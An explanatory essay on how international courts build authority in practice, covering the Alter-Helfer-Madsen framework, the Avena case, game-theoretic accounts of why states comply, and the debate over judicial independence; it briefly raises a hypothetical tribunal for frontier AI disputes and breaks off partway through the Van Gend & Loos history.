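# How international courts gain authority in practice, and whether a tribunal for frontier AI disputes could

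## What it means for an international court to have authority

An international court is a standing body of independent judges that decides cases under international law and issues binding rulings. There were nearly two dozen in 2016. The best known are the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague, which is the United Nations' court for disputes between states; the European Court of Justice, which interprets European Union law; and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, where individuals can bring complaints against governments. Others deal with trade, war crimes or the commercial law of one region.

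International courts have no police force and no say over any government's budget, whereas a national court that orders a ministry to pay compensation has the rest of the state behind it. Vidigal (2025), in *Courts without Power*, writes that international courts lack *potestas*, the power to coerce, and depend on *auctoritas*, roughly a standing that leads others to defer.

Governments sometimes change their laws in response to an international court's ruling, even when the ruling does not bind them. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the United Kingdom over its ban on voting by prisoners. The United Kingdom publicly rejected the judgment and, as of 2016, refused to comply. Ireland was not a party to the case and was not bound by the ruling, but it changed its own prisoner-voting law in response. Alter, Helfer and Madsen (2016) wanted a way to describe a court whose rulings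 can be followed by other governments even when the losing party defies them. *How Context Shapes the Authority of International Courts* mentions the episode in a footnote and supplies most of the vocabulary for this subject.

### How a court gets its mandate and its cases

States create most international courts by treaty, and the treaty gives the court a legal right to decide certain disputes. That right is the court's formal mandate, or de jure authority. The criminal tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia were instead set up by the UN Security Council under its own powers. Unlike arbitrators, international judges are on the bench before the dispute arises, and the litigants do not pick them. They decide a series of cases under existing procedures, so they have to think about readers other than the two parties, such as governments that might be sued next and have good reason to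 study the judgment.

A mandate does little to guarantee that an international court will have authority in practice. The law the court oversees may be broken constantly without anyone filing a complaint, or losing parties may ignore its rulings.

Jurisdiction, the power to hear a given case, starts with a state's consent. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) describes two ways a state can consent to the ICJ's jurisdiction. It can file a declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction in general, as the United States did in 1946 (it withdrew in 1985), or it can join a treaty that sends one category of disputes to the court. Jurisdiction is compulsory when a state's earlier, general consent allows the court to hear a case against it without its consent to that particular case. At many newer courts, a state accepts compulsory jurisdiction by joining the treaty, so it cannot receive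 the treaty's benefits without also accepting the court's jurisdiction.

States can agree to appear before a tribunal without agreeing to obey it. They could, for example, accept compulsory arbitration with a non-binding outcome. For the ICJ, the duty to obey comes from Article 94 of the UN Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with decisions in cases to which it is a party. If the losing state does not comply, the winner can turn to the Security Council, which may act if it thinks action necessary, but any of the five permanent members can veto that action.

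International courts differ in who may bring a case. In contentious cases the ICJ hears only states, and many sound claims never reach it because governments weigh a lawsuit against their other interests with the opposing state. The two European courts accept cases from a wider range of parties, and regional courts elsewhere have copied them. At courts on the human-rights model, individuals can petition directly or through a commission once they have exhausted the remedies at home. At courts on the European Union model, private parties and supervisory bodies can start some proceedings, and national judges can send questions to the court through a procedure called a preliminary reference. For example, if an importer sues a customs office in a national court and the outcome depends on a regional treaty, the judge pauses the case, asks the international court what the treaty means, and applies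 the answer when giving judgment. The customs office then receives the order from a domestic judge, whom it is used to obeying.

Two other procedures that come up often are provisional measures and advisory opinions. Provisional measures are interim orders that preserve the existing situation while a case is pending. When Mexico sued the United States in January 2003 over Mexican nationals on death row, the ICJ took less than a month to prohibit the execution of certain prisoners before a final decision, according to *International Court of Justice*, the International Law Group's digest of the case. An advisory opinion answers a legal question from an authorised body, such as the UN General Assembly, outside any lawsuit. It has no losing party and does not bind as a judgment does. The ICJ gave one in February 2019 on the separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius.

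### Authority in fact

Alter and colleagues say that a court has authority in fact (de facto authority) with a given audience when that audience recognises an obligation to comply with the court's rulings and takes meaningful action toward giving them full effect. A minister who calls a judgment binding but does nothing to carry it out does not meet this standard, nor does a government whose conduct merely happens to match what the court ordered.

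"Audience" here means any group whose response to rulings matters: the litigants, officials and national judges, the wider legal community, and the public. What counts as recognition depends on the group. A defendant state can recognise a ruling by announcing that it intends to comply, but Alter and colleagues also infer recognition from a government's decision to implement the judgment. Campaigners and opposition politicians recognise a ruling when they cite it as binding law while pressing a government to change course.

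Meaningful action is harder to define. Full compliance by the losing party is enough, but the definition doesn't require it, because many judgments need a legislature, a ministry, a court and perhaps a provincial government to act together, and these bodies often disagree. Paying compensation, revising a law and reopening a trial all count, as does a bar association's work spelling out the steps a judgment requires, and there is no deadline for any of them.

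The scheme is based entirely on conduct and statements that an outsider can observe. Alter and colleagues say their measure does not depend on why anyone defers to a court, and this choice has drawn the most serious criticism of their work.

### From no authority to popular authority

The lowest level is a court that has a mandate but no authority in practice. People identify violations but don't bring cases, and everyone generally ignores any rulings the court makes. The East African Court of Justice had no authority in practice among the region's businesses when the legal scholar James Gathii interviewed them. They told him that breaches of the regional trade rules were widespread and that they saw the court as no help.

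Narrow authority covers only the parties to a case. The usual sign is that the loser publicly acknowledges a duty to comply and then takes meaningful steps to do so. In 2014, the ICJ ruled against Chile over its maritime boundary with Peru and against Japan over whaling. Leaders in both countries said they intended to comply, though gradually in Chile's case and only partially in Japan's. Authority stays narrow if the parties obey but everyone else keeps disregarding the same rules and few of the people harmed sue.

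Authority becomes intermediate when it reaches likely future litigants and the court's "compliance partners", Alter's term for the officials, agencies and national judges who can put international law into effect. An early sign is a growing number of different plaintiffs. A better sign is governments revising their laws to avoid being sued. British authorities were already screening new legislation against the European Convention on Human Rights in the 1980s, and Colombian officials have tried to anticipate how the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, the regional court for Latin America, might rule on indigenous land.

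A court has extensive authority when its audience includes the wider legal community of practising lawyers, scholars, industries and campaign groups. Signs of this include textbooks on the court's case law, a specialised bar, organisations that use litigation as a strategy, and civil servants who raise the prospect of a lawsuit while a policy is still in draft. The Andean Tribunal of Justice, which serves a group of South American states, has extensive authority in intellectual property but at best narrow authority in the rest of its jurisdiction. Even when a court has extensive authority, lawyers argue constantly about what its rulings mean, and individual governments may refuse to follow some of them.

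Popular authority would extend to the general public. Alter and colleagues suggest that the highest courts of Germany and the United States arguably have it. They do not attribute it to any international court, and by 2016 nobody had used their measure to look for it.

They argue that a court need not gain these levels in order, although their diagram draws the middle three as circles one inside another. Each level concerns different people with different stakes. A government that has just lost a case has a reason to resist the ruling that a law professor or an official in a neighbouring country does not have. Ireland's reform is an example of intermediate authority without narrow authority. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for atrocities, arguably has extensive authority without the levels below it, since lawyers and activists everywhere organise their work around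 it but the governments whose help it most needs often do not cooperate. A court can also lose authority, and its level of authority can differ by country and subject. Among states whose legal systems draw on Islamic law, the ICJ had narrow authority in territorial disputes and none in disputes over diplomatic immunity.

Scholars assign these grades by judgment, without a fixed threshold. The summary table in the 2016 work lists the International Criminal Court as having no narrow authority in cases started by the Security Council or the prosecutor, but another entry in the table, drawn from a different contributor, describes its narrow authority as declining. The text gives the commercial court for mostly francophone Africa as a possible example of extensive authority without the lower levels, while the table lists it as having all three levels among a small elite. Alter and colleagues say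 they care less about pinpointing a level than about spotting movement and variation, which seems the right way to use the scheme. A claim that a court's authority rose or shrank with a particular audience can be tested against the record and is much more informative than the label alone.

It is also unclear whether one definition can cover all these audiences. *International Courts' de facto Authority and its Justification* (2018) argues that the definition best fits the relation between a court and the parties. Beyond the parties, on this view, courts exert authority mainly by setting reference points that other lawyers can hardly avoid in legal argument. Venzke, in *Understanding the Authority of International Courts and Tribunals*, likewise treats delegation by states as at best a starting point. An advocate who cites a precedent to explain why it does not apply is responding to the court,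 but it would be odd to say that she is complying with it.

### The Avena case

The case Mexico brought against the United States in 2003 shows how the test works when different parts of a state act differently. Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, police who detain a foreigner must tell them without delay of their right to have their country's consulate informed. The United States had also joined an optional protocol that sent disputes about the convention to the ICJ. In *Avena and Other Mexican Nationals*, decided on 31 March 2004, the ICJ found that American authorities had failed to inform 51 named Mexicans of this right. It ordered the United States to provide "review and reconsideration" of their convictions and sentences, by means of its own choosing. The order applied even where US state rules barred the claim because the prisoner had raised it too late.

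The federal government disagreed with the ICJ's reading of the convention, but on 28 February 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum declaring that the United States would meet its obligations under the judgment by having state courts give effect to it. On 7 March, the Secretary of State gave notice that the country was leaving the optional protocol.

José Ernesto Medellín, one of the 51, was on death row in Texas for murder. He asked the Texas courts for a fresh review based on the judgment and the memorandum, and they refused. In March 2008 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that refusal by six votes to three. It said nobody disputed that *Avena* created an obligation for the United States under international law. But it held that a treaty obligation is enforceable in American courts only if the treaty was meant to have that effect by itself or Congress passes a statute to implement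 it, and neither was true here. The majority read "undertakes to comply" as a promise of future action by the political branches. The Charter's remedy is referral to the Security Council, where the United States holds a veto, and the majority took this as evidence that the drafters had not expected domestic judges to enforce ICJ rulings. It also held that the President could not make the judgment enforceable in domestic courts on his own. The Court added that Medellín's side had not identified any country that treats ICJ judgments as binding in its domestic courts.

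A few state courts and officials gave relief anyway. Alter and colleagues cite a 2012 Nevada decision, *Gutierrez v. State*, and report that at least one prisoner had his death sentence commuted. The State Department instructed police how to give consular notice. As of 2016, Congress had passed none of the bills introduced to implement the judgment, and some of the prisoners were executed without review.

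Alter and colleagues count this as authority in fact. The executive recognized the judgment in its memorandum and took a consequential step by directing state courts to act, even though Texas and the Supreme Court's majority then blocked that step. Leaving the protocol is harder to classify. It did not repudiate the existing judgment, but it removed the ICJ's power to hear future cases of this kind against the United States, which is a poor sign for the court's authority beyond the parties.

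Even if this classification is right, it sets a low bar for authority, because Mexico did not receive most of what it won. In *Avena*, part of a government treated the ruling as binding and acted on it despite some political damage. Such an effort can fail when, as in this case, the officials who accept the obligation do not control the courts that have to carry it out.

### Compliance, legitimacy and power

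Compliance is conduct that matches what a ruling requires, whatever the reason. It can occur without authority, as when a state had already planned to do what the court ordered, and authority can exist without full compliance, as in *Avena*. Ranking courts by the number of judgments obeyed will therefore give different results from ranking them by the two-part test.

Legitimacy can mean an audience's belief that a court has the right to rule, or the moral justification of that right, whatever anyone believes. Alter and colleagues keep both senses separate from authority. A court might meet every philosophical criterion for legitimacy and still have no cases, or might be widely obeyed but hard to justify. They separate the concepts partly because conduct is easier to observe than belief. They also think that a court's legal right to rule is less contentious than that of other international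 bodies, because states usually consented to it. The strongest reason, which they take from Birgit Peters and Johan Karlsson Schaffer, is that building legitimacy into the definition of authority makes illegitimate authority a contradiction in terms, so nobody can then study how people come to resist an institution that in fact governs them.

Power is a court's ability to move governments and private actors in the direction the law indicates, and it depends on how far the court's authority extends. Alter and colleagues picture that authority as a cone. Its width is the range of audiences that accept the court's rulings, and its height is the range of subjects and countries over which they do so. The Arab Investment Court hears only a small class of disputes between firms and Arab League states, so it would have little power even if every audience accepted all its rulings. The Andean Tribunal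 has a broad mandate but real authority over only one part of it. The two European courts have authority across a wide range of audiences, subjects and countries, though with gaps.

### Whether a measure can ignore motives

Capps and Palmer Olsen (2021) argue in *Explaining Power and Authority in International Courts* that a measure confined to visible conduct cannot identify authority. They imagine a North African court that orders Morocco to return religious artefacts to Western Sahara, and Morocco returns them. Morocco may have accepted the court's judgment in place of its own, which is what philosophers usually mean by deferring to authority. But it may have feared for its reputation or expected other states to retaliate. It may have changed its mind about the artefacts because of the pleadings, or it may have intended to return them all along and gone to court to make trouble for the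 other side. Since an observer would see the same event in every case, they say that calling all of these authority loses the distinction between obeying a court, being persuaded by it and being pressured to comply.

The requirement of recognition is only of limited help in ruling out coincidence. A government that says it is bound has done more than happen to act as the court ordered, but governments tend to say they are obeying the law whatever their motives. Recognition may also be inferred from the act of implementing a judgment, so the first half of the test can add nothing to the second in exactly the cases where an independent check would be useful. The philosopher Andreas Føllesdal raises the opposite objection, that looking for recognition at all is already close to studying motives.

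A 2018 book by the same scholars had already explained why the framework leaves motives out. The book applied the framework to thirteen courts, according to *International Court Authority*, the International Law Observer's notice of it. It says that people respond to authority out of habit, coercion, ethical concern or calculation, that several of these may operate at once, and that it can be impossible to know which. Capps and Palmer Olsen quote this passage and think it a poor reason to ignore motives, but *Avena* shows how hard motives can be to identify. Persuasion is unlikely to explain the memorandum, because the administration thought the ICJ had misread the treaty. But the U.S. Supreme Court listed the interests behind it as ensuring reciprocal observance of the convention, protecting relations with foreign governments and demonstrating commitment to international law. The first is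 largely self-interest, since Americans arrested abroad depend on the same right, and the last looks more like deference. No record of the decision is likely to show how much each interest mattered.

Capps and Palmer Olsen want the analyst to interpret the actors' reasons, but they concede that those reasons are hidden, so their method does not settle the matter by observation either. The two-part test is still useful for comparing how audiences treat courts. It is less useful for predicting what a government will do once obeying becomes burdensome, because it does not distinguish a state that feels bound from one that complies to protect its reputation, and the latter may stop complying when its reputation is no longer at stake.

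Some people have proposed an international body to rule on disputes over the training, release, security or effects of the most capable ("frontier") AI models, but no such body exists.

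## Theories of why governments obey courts that cannot force them

An international body for AI disputes would share the main weakness of every existing international court, the inability to force governments to carry out its orders. Governments often obey anyway. In 1872 an arbitral tribunal ordered Great Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for damage done by the *Alabama*, a ship built in Britain and sold to the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain paid, even though the tribunal had no way to collect the money.

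For much of the twentieth century, lawyers gave little thought to why governments obey courts that cannot force them. As *Adjudication and the International Order* (Vidigal, 2025) recounts, many assumed that states would obey because agreements are binding, while others held that whatever happens after a judgment is politics and no concern of the court. Political scientists later argued at length over why states follow international law in general. *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (Ginsburg and McAdams, 2004) asks the narrower question of why a government that has resisted a rule, or disputed its meaning, would give way once a third party has ruled. The government already knew about the rule and the other side's complaint, so the ruling itself must have added something.

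### A ruling as a focal point

Ginsburg and McAdams start from disputes in which the two sides want different things but both fear a clash. Suppose states A and B claim the same island, and each can insist on its claim or yield. Game theorists call this Hawk/Dove. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A insists | −10, −10 | 3, 0 |
| A yields | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

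If A expects B to insist, A does better by yielding, since 0 beats −10. If A expects B to yield, A does better by insisting, since 3 beats 1. The same holds for B. The game therefore has two outcomes in which each side makes a definite choice and neither gains by changing course alone (Nash equilibria). A gets the island in one, and B gets it in the other. The payoffs don't determine which occurs. If each side hopes the other will back down, both insist and both lose 10.

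Now a court declares that the island belongs to A. The court has no troops, and the payoffs in the table stay the same. But if B thinks A will act on the ruling, B expects 0 from yielding and −10 from insisting, so it yields. A, expecting this, insists and gets 3. Each side is doing the best it can given what it expects of the other, so both follow the ruling without being forced. B should yield if it sees more than a one-in-six chance that A will stand firm. A needs more confidence, because it should insist only if the chance that B will defy the ruling is below one in six.

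A focal point is a feature that draws everyone's expectations to one equilibrium among several, an effect the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960. Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* illustrates it with strangers sitting in a circle who each write down the name of one player. If all the names match, everyone gets $100 and the person named gets $200; otherwise nobody gets anything. Just before they write, someone puts a crown on one player's head. The crown changes no payoff, but everyone now has a reason to write that player's name. If the organisers instead pay players $100 each time someone writes their name, all the players will write their own names and the crown will have no effect. Like the crown, an arbitrator without power can choose among equilibria but cannot create one.

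The island game also shows why a state would agree to go to court before knowing who will win. Without a court, the two sides may end up in a third equilibrium, in which each insists with probability 1/6. Each side can then expect 5/6 of a point, compared with 1.5 points from an even chance of winning in court. Once the court has ruled, the loser has 0 and would like another try. Myerson points out that arbitration by coin toss breaks down if the disappointed player can demand a new arbitrator and a new toss, which suggests that a court will be weaker when the loser can take the same dispute somewhere else.

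States often manage without a court because they share a convention, for example that whoever possessed a territory first keeps it. But two governments may disagree about whether planting a flag counts as possession, or about who landed first. According to Ginsburg and McAdams, an adjudicator can help with either kind of doubt by clarifying the convention or giving the parties better information about the facts. They expect this to work for borders, other property-like disputes and diplomatic immunities. One of their examples is the ICJ's decision on the North Sea continental shelf, which let Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands go ahead with extracting gas and minerals. They reviewed the ICJ's whole docket and found strong support for the theory, though the use of force marks the limit of what the court can do.

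A ruling in A's favour changes nothing if B is so strong that it would gain 1 from a clash instead of losing 10. B then does better by insisting whatever A does, and A's best reply is to yield. A weaker state may also refuse to give way if it fears what others will conclude. Myerson imagines two neighbours with a fruit bush growing through the fence between them. They may fight over the bush every day, at a loss, because whoever gave it up would be expected to give up everything else. A government has a similar reason to defy a court over something small if it thinks obeying in one case will invite claims in ten others.

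The theory easily explains why a loser stays off an island, since going there would start a fight, but it explains the *Alabama* case less well. Britain had to pay money, and the theory covers this only if refusing would have led to a confrontation that both countries wanted to avoid. The game also doesn't explain why states turn to judges in particular. Myerson acknowledges that almost any method of picking a leader would work, including a chess tournament, and that an equilibrium in which everybody gives way to a bully is just as stable as a fair one.

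Vidigal fills this gap by combining expectations with legitimacy. Some officials defer to a court because they think they ought to. Others would rather ignore it, but they know that other governments treat its rulings as special and will adjust their conduct to them, so they have to plan for that. On this account, a court's reputation as a court makes its rulings focal. That seems right, but it also means that the focal-point theory cannot explain how a new court gets started, because nobody yet expects anyone to listen to it.

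### When both sides would rather cheat

Many treaties deal with a different problem. Suppose that two countries have agreed to keep tariffs low.

| | B cooperates | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by cooperating. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by cooperating. Cheating is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both cheat and get 1 when they could have had 3. A court that orders both countries to cooperate doesn't change these payoffs, so A would still do better by cheating even if it were certain that B would obey.

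Cooperation becomes possible if the countries deal with each other year after year and retaliate. Take the harshest rule, under which each country cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. Let δ, the discount factor, be what one point next year is worth today. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

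3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. A government that values next year's benefits at less than half of this year's, perhaps because it expects to be out of office, will cheat.

The calculation so far leaves no role for a court because it assumes that both countries can tell when one of them has cheated. In practice, a new food-safety rule might be a disguised trade barrier or an honest health measure. If the injured country recognises only half of breaches and otherwise keeps cooperating, the discount factor needed for cooperation rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. If it recognises only a quarter, the threshold is 0.8. The general formula is 1/(1 + p), where p is the probability of recognising a breach. A court that publicly establishes who cheated brings the threshold back down. It can also stop a country from retaliating against a partner that did nothing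 wrong and would regard the retaliation as cheating.

*Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (Posner and Yoo, 2005) argues that a tribunal supplies information, while the parties' ability to retaliate against each other enforces its rulings. In the paper's example, a treaty fixes a border along a river, and each state would like some land on the far bank. Fear of retaliation keeps both on their own side without any court. A tribunal becomes useful when the treaty is ambiguous or the facts are unclear, because the two governments may then sincerely disagree about who has crossed the border. On this view, a ruling should achieve little for a country that cannot retaliate.

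A government may obey a court because other countries might punish it if it doesn't. *Courts as Coordinators* (Johns 2012) models a court that reveals no private information and whose rulings bind nobody. Litigation is costly, and the parties can bargain before and after the ruling. Rulings still have an effect in the model because they coordinate punishment by states with no stake in the dispute, which join in so that they can benefit from using the court later. Enforcement should therefore be strongest among states that all expect to sue some day, because a state that never expects to need the court lacks this reason to help punish others.

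Vidigal uses legal scholar Robert Ellickson's study of ranchers in Shasta County, California, to describe how these pressures add up. The ranchers settled most disputes without the state. They relied on guilt, retaliation by the injured neighbour, gossip, and rules made by voluntary organisations, and they regarded calling in the authorities as itself a punishment. International society has rough equivalents of these pressures but lacks an effective government above them. When a court declares that a state has broken the law, other states at least know whom to blame, and the injured state can present its countermeasures as lawful.

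It is often hard to tell from a single case whether a losing government complied to avoid a clash, to protect its reputation or because it feared third parties. The theories differ mainly in where they predict compliance will fail. The focal-point account predicts failure where one side does not mind a fight, and Johns's account predicts it where bystanders have no future use for the court.

### The dispute over independent judges

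If a tribunal is a source of information, both sides need to find its judges believable. Posner and Yoo draw from this the unusual conclusion that governments should keep control of the judges.

Posner and Yoo call a tribunal dependent when the states in a dispute appoint its members to decide only that dispute. In traditional arbitration, each state picks one arbitrator and those two pick a third. If the arbitrators displease the states, nobody will use them again. A tribunal is independent when it has compulsory jurisdiction and its judges have fixed terms and protected salaries. Posner and Yoo treat independence as a matter of degree, ranging from the single-dispute arbitrator to the full court. They argue that independent judges are free to decide according to moral ideals, or the interests of private groups or outside states, and that governments will stop using judges who do so.

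Posner and Yoo answer the objection that independence works well in national courts by arguing that national judges are less free than they look. A legislature can change the law they apply or cut their funds, and a government can appoint different successors. Posner and Yoo ask the reader to imagine the United States with courts but no Congress or President. Some people would still bring disputes to the judges, but the judges would have little power. They say an international court is in the same position.

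For evidence, Posner and Yoo compared the performance of six systems: the European Court of Justice, the European Court of Human Rights, the ICJ, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, the panels that heard trade disputes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and the World Trade Organization (WTO) system that replaced those panels in 1995. They found that greater independence did not improve performance and might have harmed it. GATT, which they class as dependent, had handled 298 cases over several decades, while they described compliance with the ICJ as "more than occasional, but not routine." The two European courts were both fairly independent and fairly successful. Posner and Yoo attributed this to Europe's political and economic unification, and concluded that the European Court of Justice was a poor model for the rest of the world.

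Six systems is a small sample, and setting Europe aside leaves four. Selection is also a serious problem, because a dependent tribunal usually hears a case only when both governments want a ruling, so the governments most likely to defy it never appear. A court with compulsory jurisdiction also hears cases that defendants tried to avoid, so it could have a lower compliance rate and still change the behaviour of more governments. Dependence did not guarantee use either. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, founded after the Hague Conference of 1899, let states choose arbitrators from a list, but by Posner and Yoo's own count it dealt with 21 cases in its first thirty years and only four afterwards, the last in 1970.

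Posner and Yoo mainly criticised the legal scholars Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter, who had published a checklist for effective international courts in 1997. As Posner and Yoo summarise it, an effective court has senior, respected judges with substantial terms, can find facts for itself and issues decisions that are binding under international law. Its judges must also decide on principle instead of power, and reason well. Helfer and Slaughter drew the list from the two European courts and thought other courts could copy it, but they recognised that success also depends on relations among the member states and on political institutions inside them.

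Helfer and Slaughter replied to Posner and Yoo in the same journal later in 2005. They disputed the theory, the method and the evidence, and proposed an alternative, which they called constrained independence. On this view, governments set up independent courts so that others will believe their promises. An investor has more reason to trust a government's promise to open a market if that government cannot choose the judge who will decide whether the promise was broken. Governments then guard against overreach in less drastic ways, such as limiting what a court may hear, controlling appointments, and subjecting its reasoning to criticism.

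Constrained independence explains why governments kept creating more independent courts. Posner and Yoo have difficulty explaining this, because they argue that dependent courts served governments better. They describe a trend towards compulsory jurisdiction and more independent judges, and suggest that governments had taken the conventional wisdom too seriously. That is possible, but governments are not usually careless about handing over power. However, constrained independence is hard to refute, because a defender can explain a successful court by its independence and an unpopular one by a lack of constraint.

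Trade offers the best comparison of the two views because the same field moved from a more dependent system to a more independent one. Defendants had many ways to block a case under GATT, but in practice they could not block one under the WTO. The trade scholars Gregory Shaffer, Manfred Elsig and Sergio Puig, whose findings Alter and colleagues report, conclude that GATT struggled to gain authority even over the parties to a case, whereas the WTO system almost immediately gained authority across all of trade law. That favours Helfer and Slaughter. But the same scholars called the WTO's authority fragile, and Posner and Yoo would expect such fragility when judges stop answering to governments.

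### Lawyers, judges and agencies inside the state

The theories so far treat a government as a single actor, which can be misleading. In the *Avena* case, the White House wanted to carry out the judgment and Texas did not. Another group of theories focuses on the people within a country who bring cases and the officials who can act on the result.

In 2000, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik and Slaughter distinguished two types of dispute resolution, interstate and transnational. In the interstate type, each national government can veto the choice of judges, the cases heard and the enforcement of decisions. In the transnational type, the judges are more independent, private parties can sue, and domestic courts enforce the result. They argued that the closer a court is to the transnational type, the more it constrains governments. As Posner and Yoo explain it, such courts benefit groups inside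 each country, which makes it politically harder for the government to disobey. For example, an exporter who has won a case will complain loudly if the government ignores the ruling.

Slaughter, then publishing as Anne-Marie Burley, had already worked out the motives with the political scientist Walter Mattli in a 1993 article on the European Court of Justice. In their account, people strengthen the court by pursuing their own interests, whether or not they care about European unity. Firms sue because European law gives them a chance of winning. Lawyers who know European law get more clients, and junior national judges gain the power to question national legislation. The law's technical language keeps politicians from paying much attention until a good deal has changed. This kind of deference should grow fastest where private parties can start cases and independent judges hear them.

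The political scientist Alec Stone Sweet added a feedback loop. When two parties cannot settle a dispute, they take it to a third, who has to give reasons for its decision. Those reasons amount to a rule that other people can use. Some of them discover that they have a claim and sue, and their cases produce more rules and more claims. Keohane and his co-authors similarly thought that a growing caseload gives a court political capital, because it shows that the court performs a needed function. The loop needs early cases to get started, however, because an unused court produces no rules that would give anyone a reason to use it.

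A court depends on its compliance partners, the officials and judges who carry out its judgments. Alter and colleagues describe several reasons why they might side with a foreign court against their own government's stated position. A minister may dislike an existing law and welcome an order to end it, or may be happy to lose a case and blame the judges when an interest group complains. A professional agency can use a ruling to defend an unpopular decision against influential clients. But an official who takes bribes for breaking the rules has no reason to support a court that enforces them.

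Alter and colleagues cite a finding by the legal scholar Alexandra Huneeus that international rulings were less likely to be implemented when more branches of government were involved. An order to pay compensation may need only a finance ministry, while an order to prosecute soldiers for an old massacre may need the police, a prosecutor and several courts.

The Caribbean Court of Justice has observed that writing its orders into national law may put the coercive power of the state behind them. But Vidigal points out that the national legal system then also determines how much recognition the international court gets, and a local court may have the last word, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Medellin*. Relying on domestic institutions therefore works best in countries whose courts are independent and open to international law, and it is of little use against a government that controls its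 own judges.

### The conditions that help or hinder a court

*International Courts*, a review in the *Annual Review of Political Science*, examines four of the most common arguments for why these courts matter and finds that each holds only under certain conditions. Alter and colleagues, with their contributors, instead compared ten courts and asked which circumstances, mostly outside the judges' control, were associated with more or less authority.

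Theories of why governments obey these courts begin with access, meaning who can sue and whether the defendant must take part. Under compulsory jurisdiction a defendant cannot stay away, so the two sides negotiate knowing that a lawsuit is possible, and a plaintiff with a good legal claim has more bargaining power. Alter and colleagues think compulsory jurisdiction may be necessary for a court to have any authority beyond the parties. Letting private parties sue also helps, because it brings to court disputes that governments would prefer to keep quiet. Alter calls courts "new-style" if they combine compulsory jurisdiction and private access with the power to rule on violations. The move from GATT to the WTO supports the point about jurisdiction, though only states can sue at the WTO. But access rules don't always matter. The International Criminal Court's authority over the parties did not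 depend on whether a government had referred its own situation or the Security Council had referred it.

A court's constituencies are the groups whose support it needs, and their interests can conflict. Campaign groups bring test cases and help a court become known, but a bold ruling in their favour may provoke a government into leaving, as Venezuela left the Inter-American system in 2013. Companies have the money to sue but often depend on the goodwill of the officials they would be suing. Many Caribbean firms told researchers that they feared retaliation if they went to the regional court, so a legal right to sue may produce few cases.

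Geopolitics can strengthen a court's authority even when the foreign powers and institutions involved never mention the court. When the World Bank or Western donors made aid depend on market reforms or respect for rights, governments had an extra reason to obey courts that enforced the same rules. This support can hurt a court if local people see the court as serving foreign interests, and Alter and colleagues partly attribute the end of southern Africa's regional tribunal to that perception. Domestic politics also matters, because a court that condemns a dictatorship may have no effect for years and then gain authority quickly when a new government wants to repudiate its predecessor.

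Judges can do something to increase their court's authority. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, accepted briefs from outsiders and let private lawyers take part, which helped create a community of trade lawyers with an interest in its work. Judges of the Caribbean court met potential users and encouraged them to file cases. But even the most skilled judges could not have let a company sue at the WTO, and the commercial court for francophone Africa can do little about an informal economy in which people settle disputes without law.

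The remaining conditions are the alternatives to litigation and the subject of the disputes. Negotiation, mediation and arbitration are usually quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, and can be kept private. The main reason businesses in East Africa did not use the regional court was that they had such alternatives, including political connections and national courts. Rival courts also draw cases away. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has had fewer chances to build authority over maritime boundaries because states tend to take those disputes to the ICJ.

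Subject matter affects how strongly people resist a court's rulings. Few people outside a profession follow disputes over patents or commercial contracts, so a court can rule on them without much opposition. Disputes over military force or systematic human rights abuses attract the attention of senior officials, who have both the motive and the means to resist. Together with the availability of alternatives to the court, this creates what Alter and colleagues call a potential paradox. A court can most easily win obedience in low-politics disputes, but it may never get those cases because the parties have so many other ways to settle them. In high-politics disputes, the court may be the only place where victims can complain, so it receives cases, but the defendants are the governments least willing to obey. The Andean Tribunal avoided this problem in intellectual property, where the subject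 was technical and many disputes were waiting for a court.

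## Courts that built authority case by case

Some international courts overcame an early shortage of cases, and the best evidence of how they did it is historical. Researchers can use case files, drafts, letters and interviews to work out who brought the early lawsuits, what the judges knew when they took them up, and what officials did with the results.

Histories of this kind are good for establishing the order of events. If a lawyer's draft of a question predates the judge's order and the wording matches, the idea probably did not start with the judge. Historians can also trace a mechanism from start to finish, which is impossible with a count of judgments. But histories can't be used to calculate how often these methods succeed, because historians mostly write about courts that came to matter, and a lawyer who tried the same methods at a court that stayed unused left no landmark case.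 It is also hard to separate causes that occurred at the same time, such as a bold judgment and a change of government.

### A customs duty on resin

The lawsuit that did most to make the European Court of Justice (ECJ) important was about an import duty on a chemical called ureaformaldehyde. In September 1960 the Dutch transport firm Van Gend & Loos imported some from West Germany, and customs charged it 8%. The firm objected that the rate had been 3% on 1 January 1958, when the treaty creating the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, took effect. The rate was now higher because a new tariff had moved the product to a different heading. Article 12 of the treaty barred member states from raising customs duties on trade with each other. The tax authorities replied that the product had belonged under adhesives, at 10%, so the duty had gone down.

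The Dutch tribunal with the final say on such disputes paused the case and asked the ECJ whether a private firm could rely on Article 12 in a national court and, if so, whether this was an unlawful increase.

The treaty gave no clear answer to the first question. Rasmussen (2014), in *Revolutionizing European law*, reconstructs from the archives how the governments kept most of the enforcement for themselves. Either the Commission, the Community's executive, or another member state could sue a member state for breaking the treaty, but the loser faced no fine. The drafters deliberately restricted individuals' direct access to the ECJ. They included preliminary references, which were optional for most national courts and compulsory for those of last instance. They rejected a stronger version that would have given the ECJ the exclusive power to interpret European law whenever it came up in a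 national case. When Pierre Pescatore, who had helped draft the treaty, predicted in 1959 how a European legal order would develop, he did not mention preliminary references.

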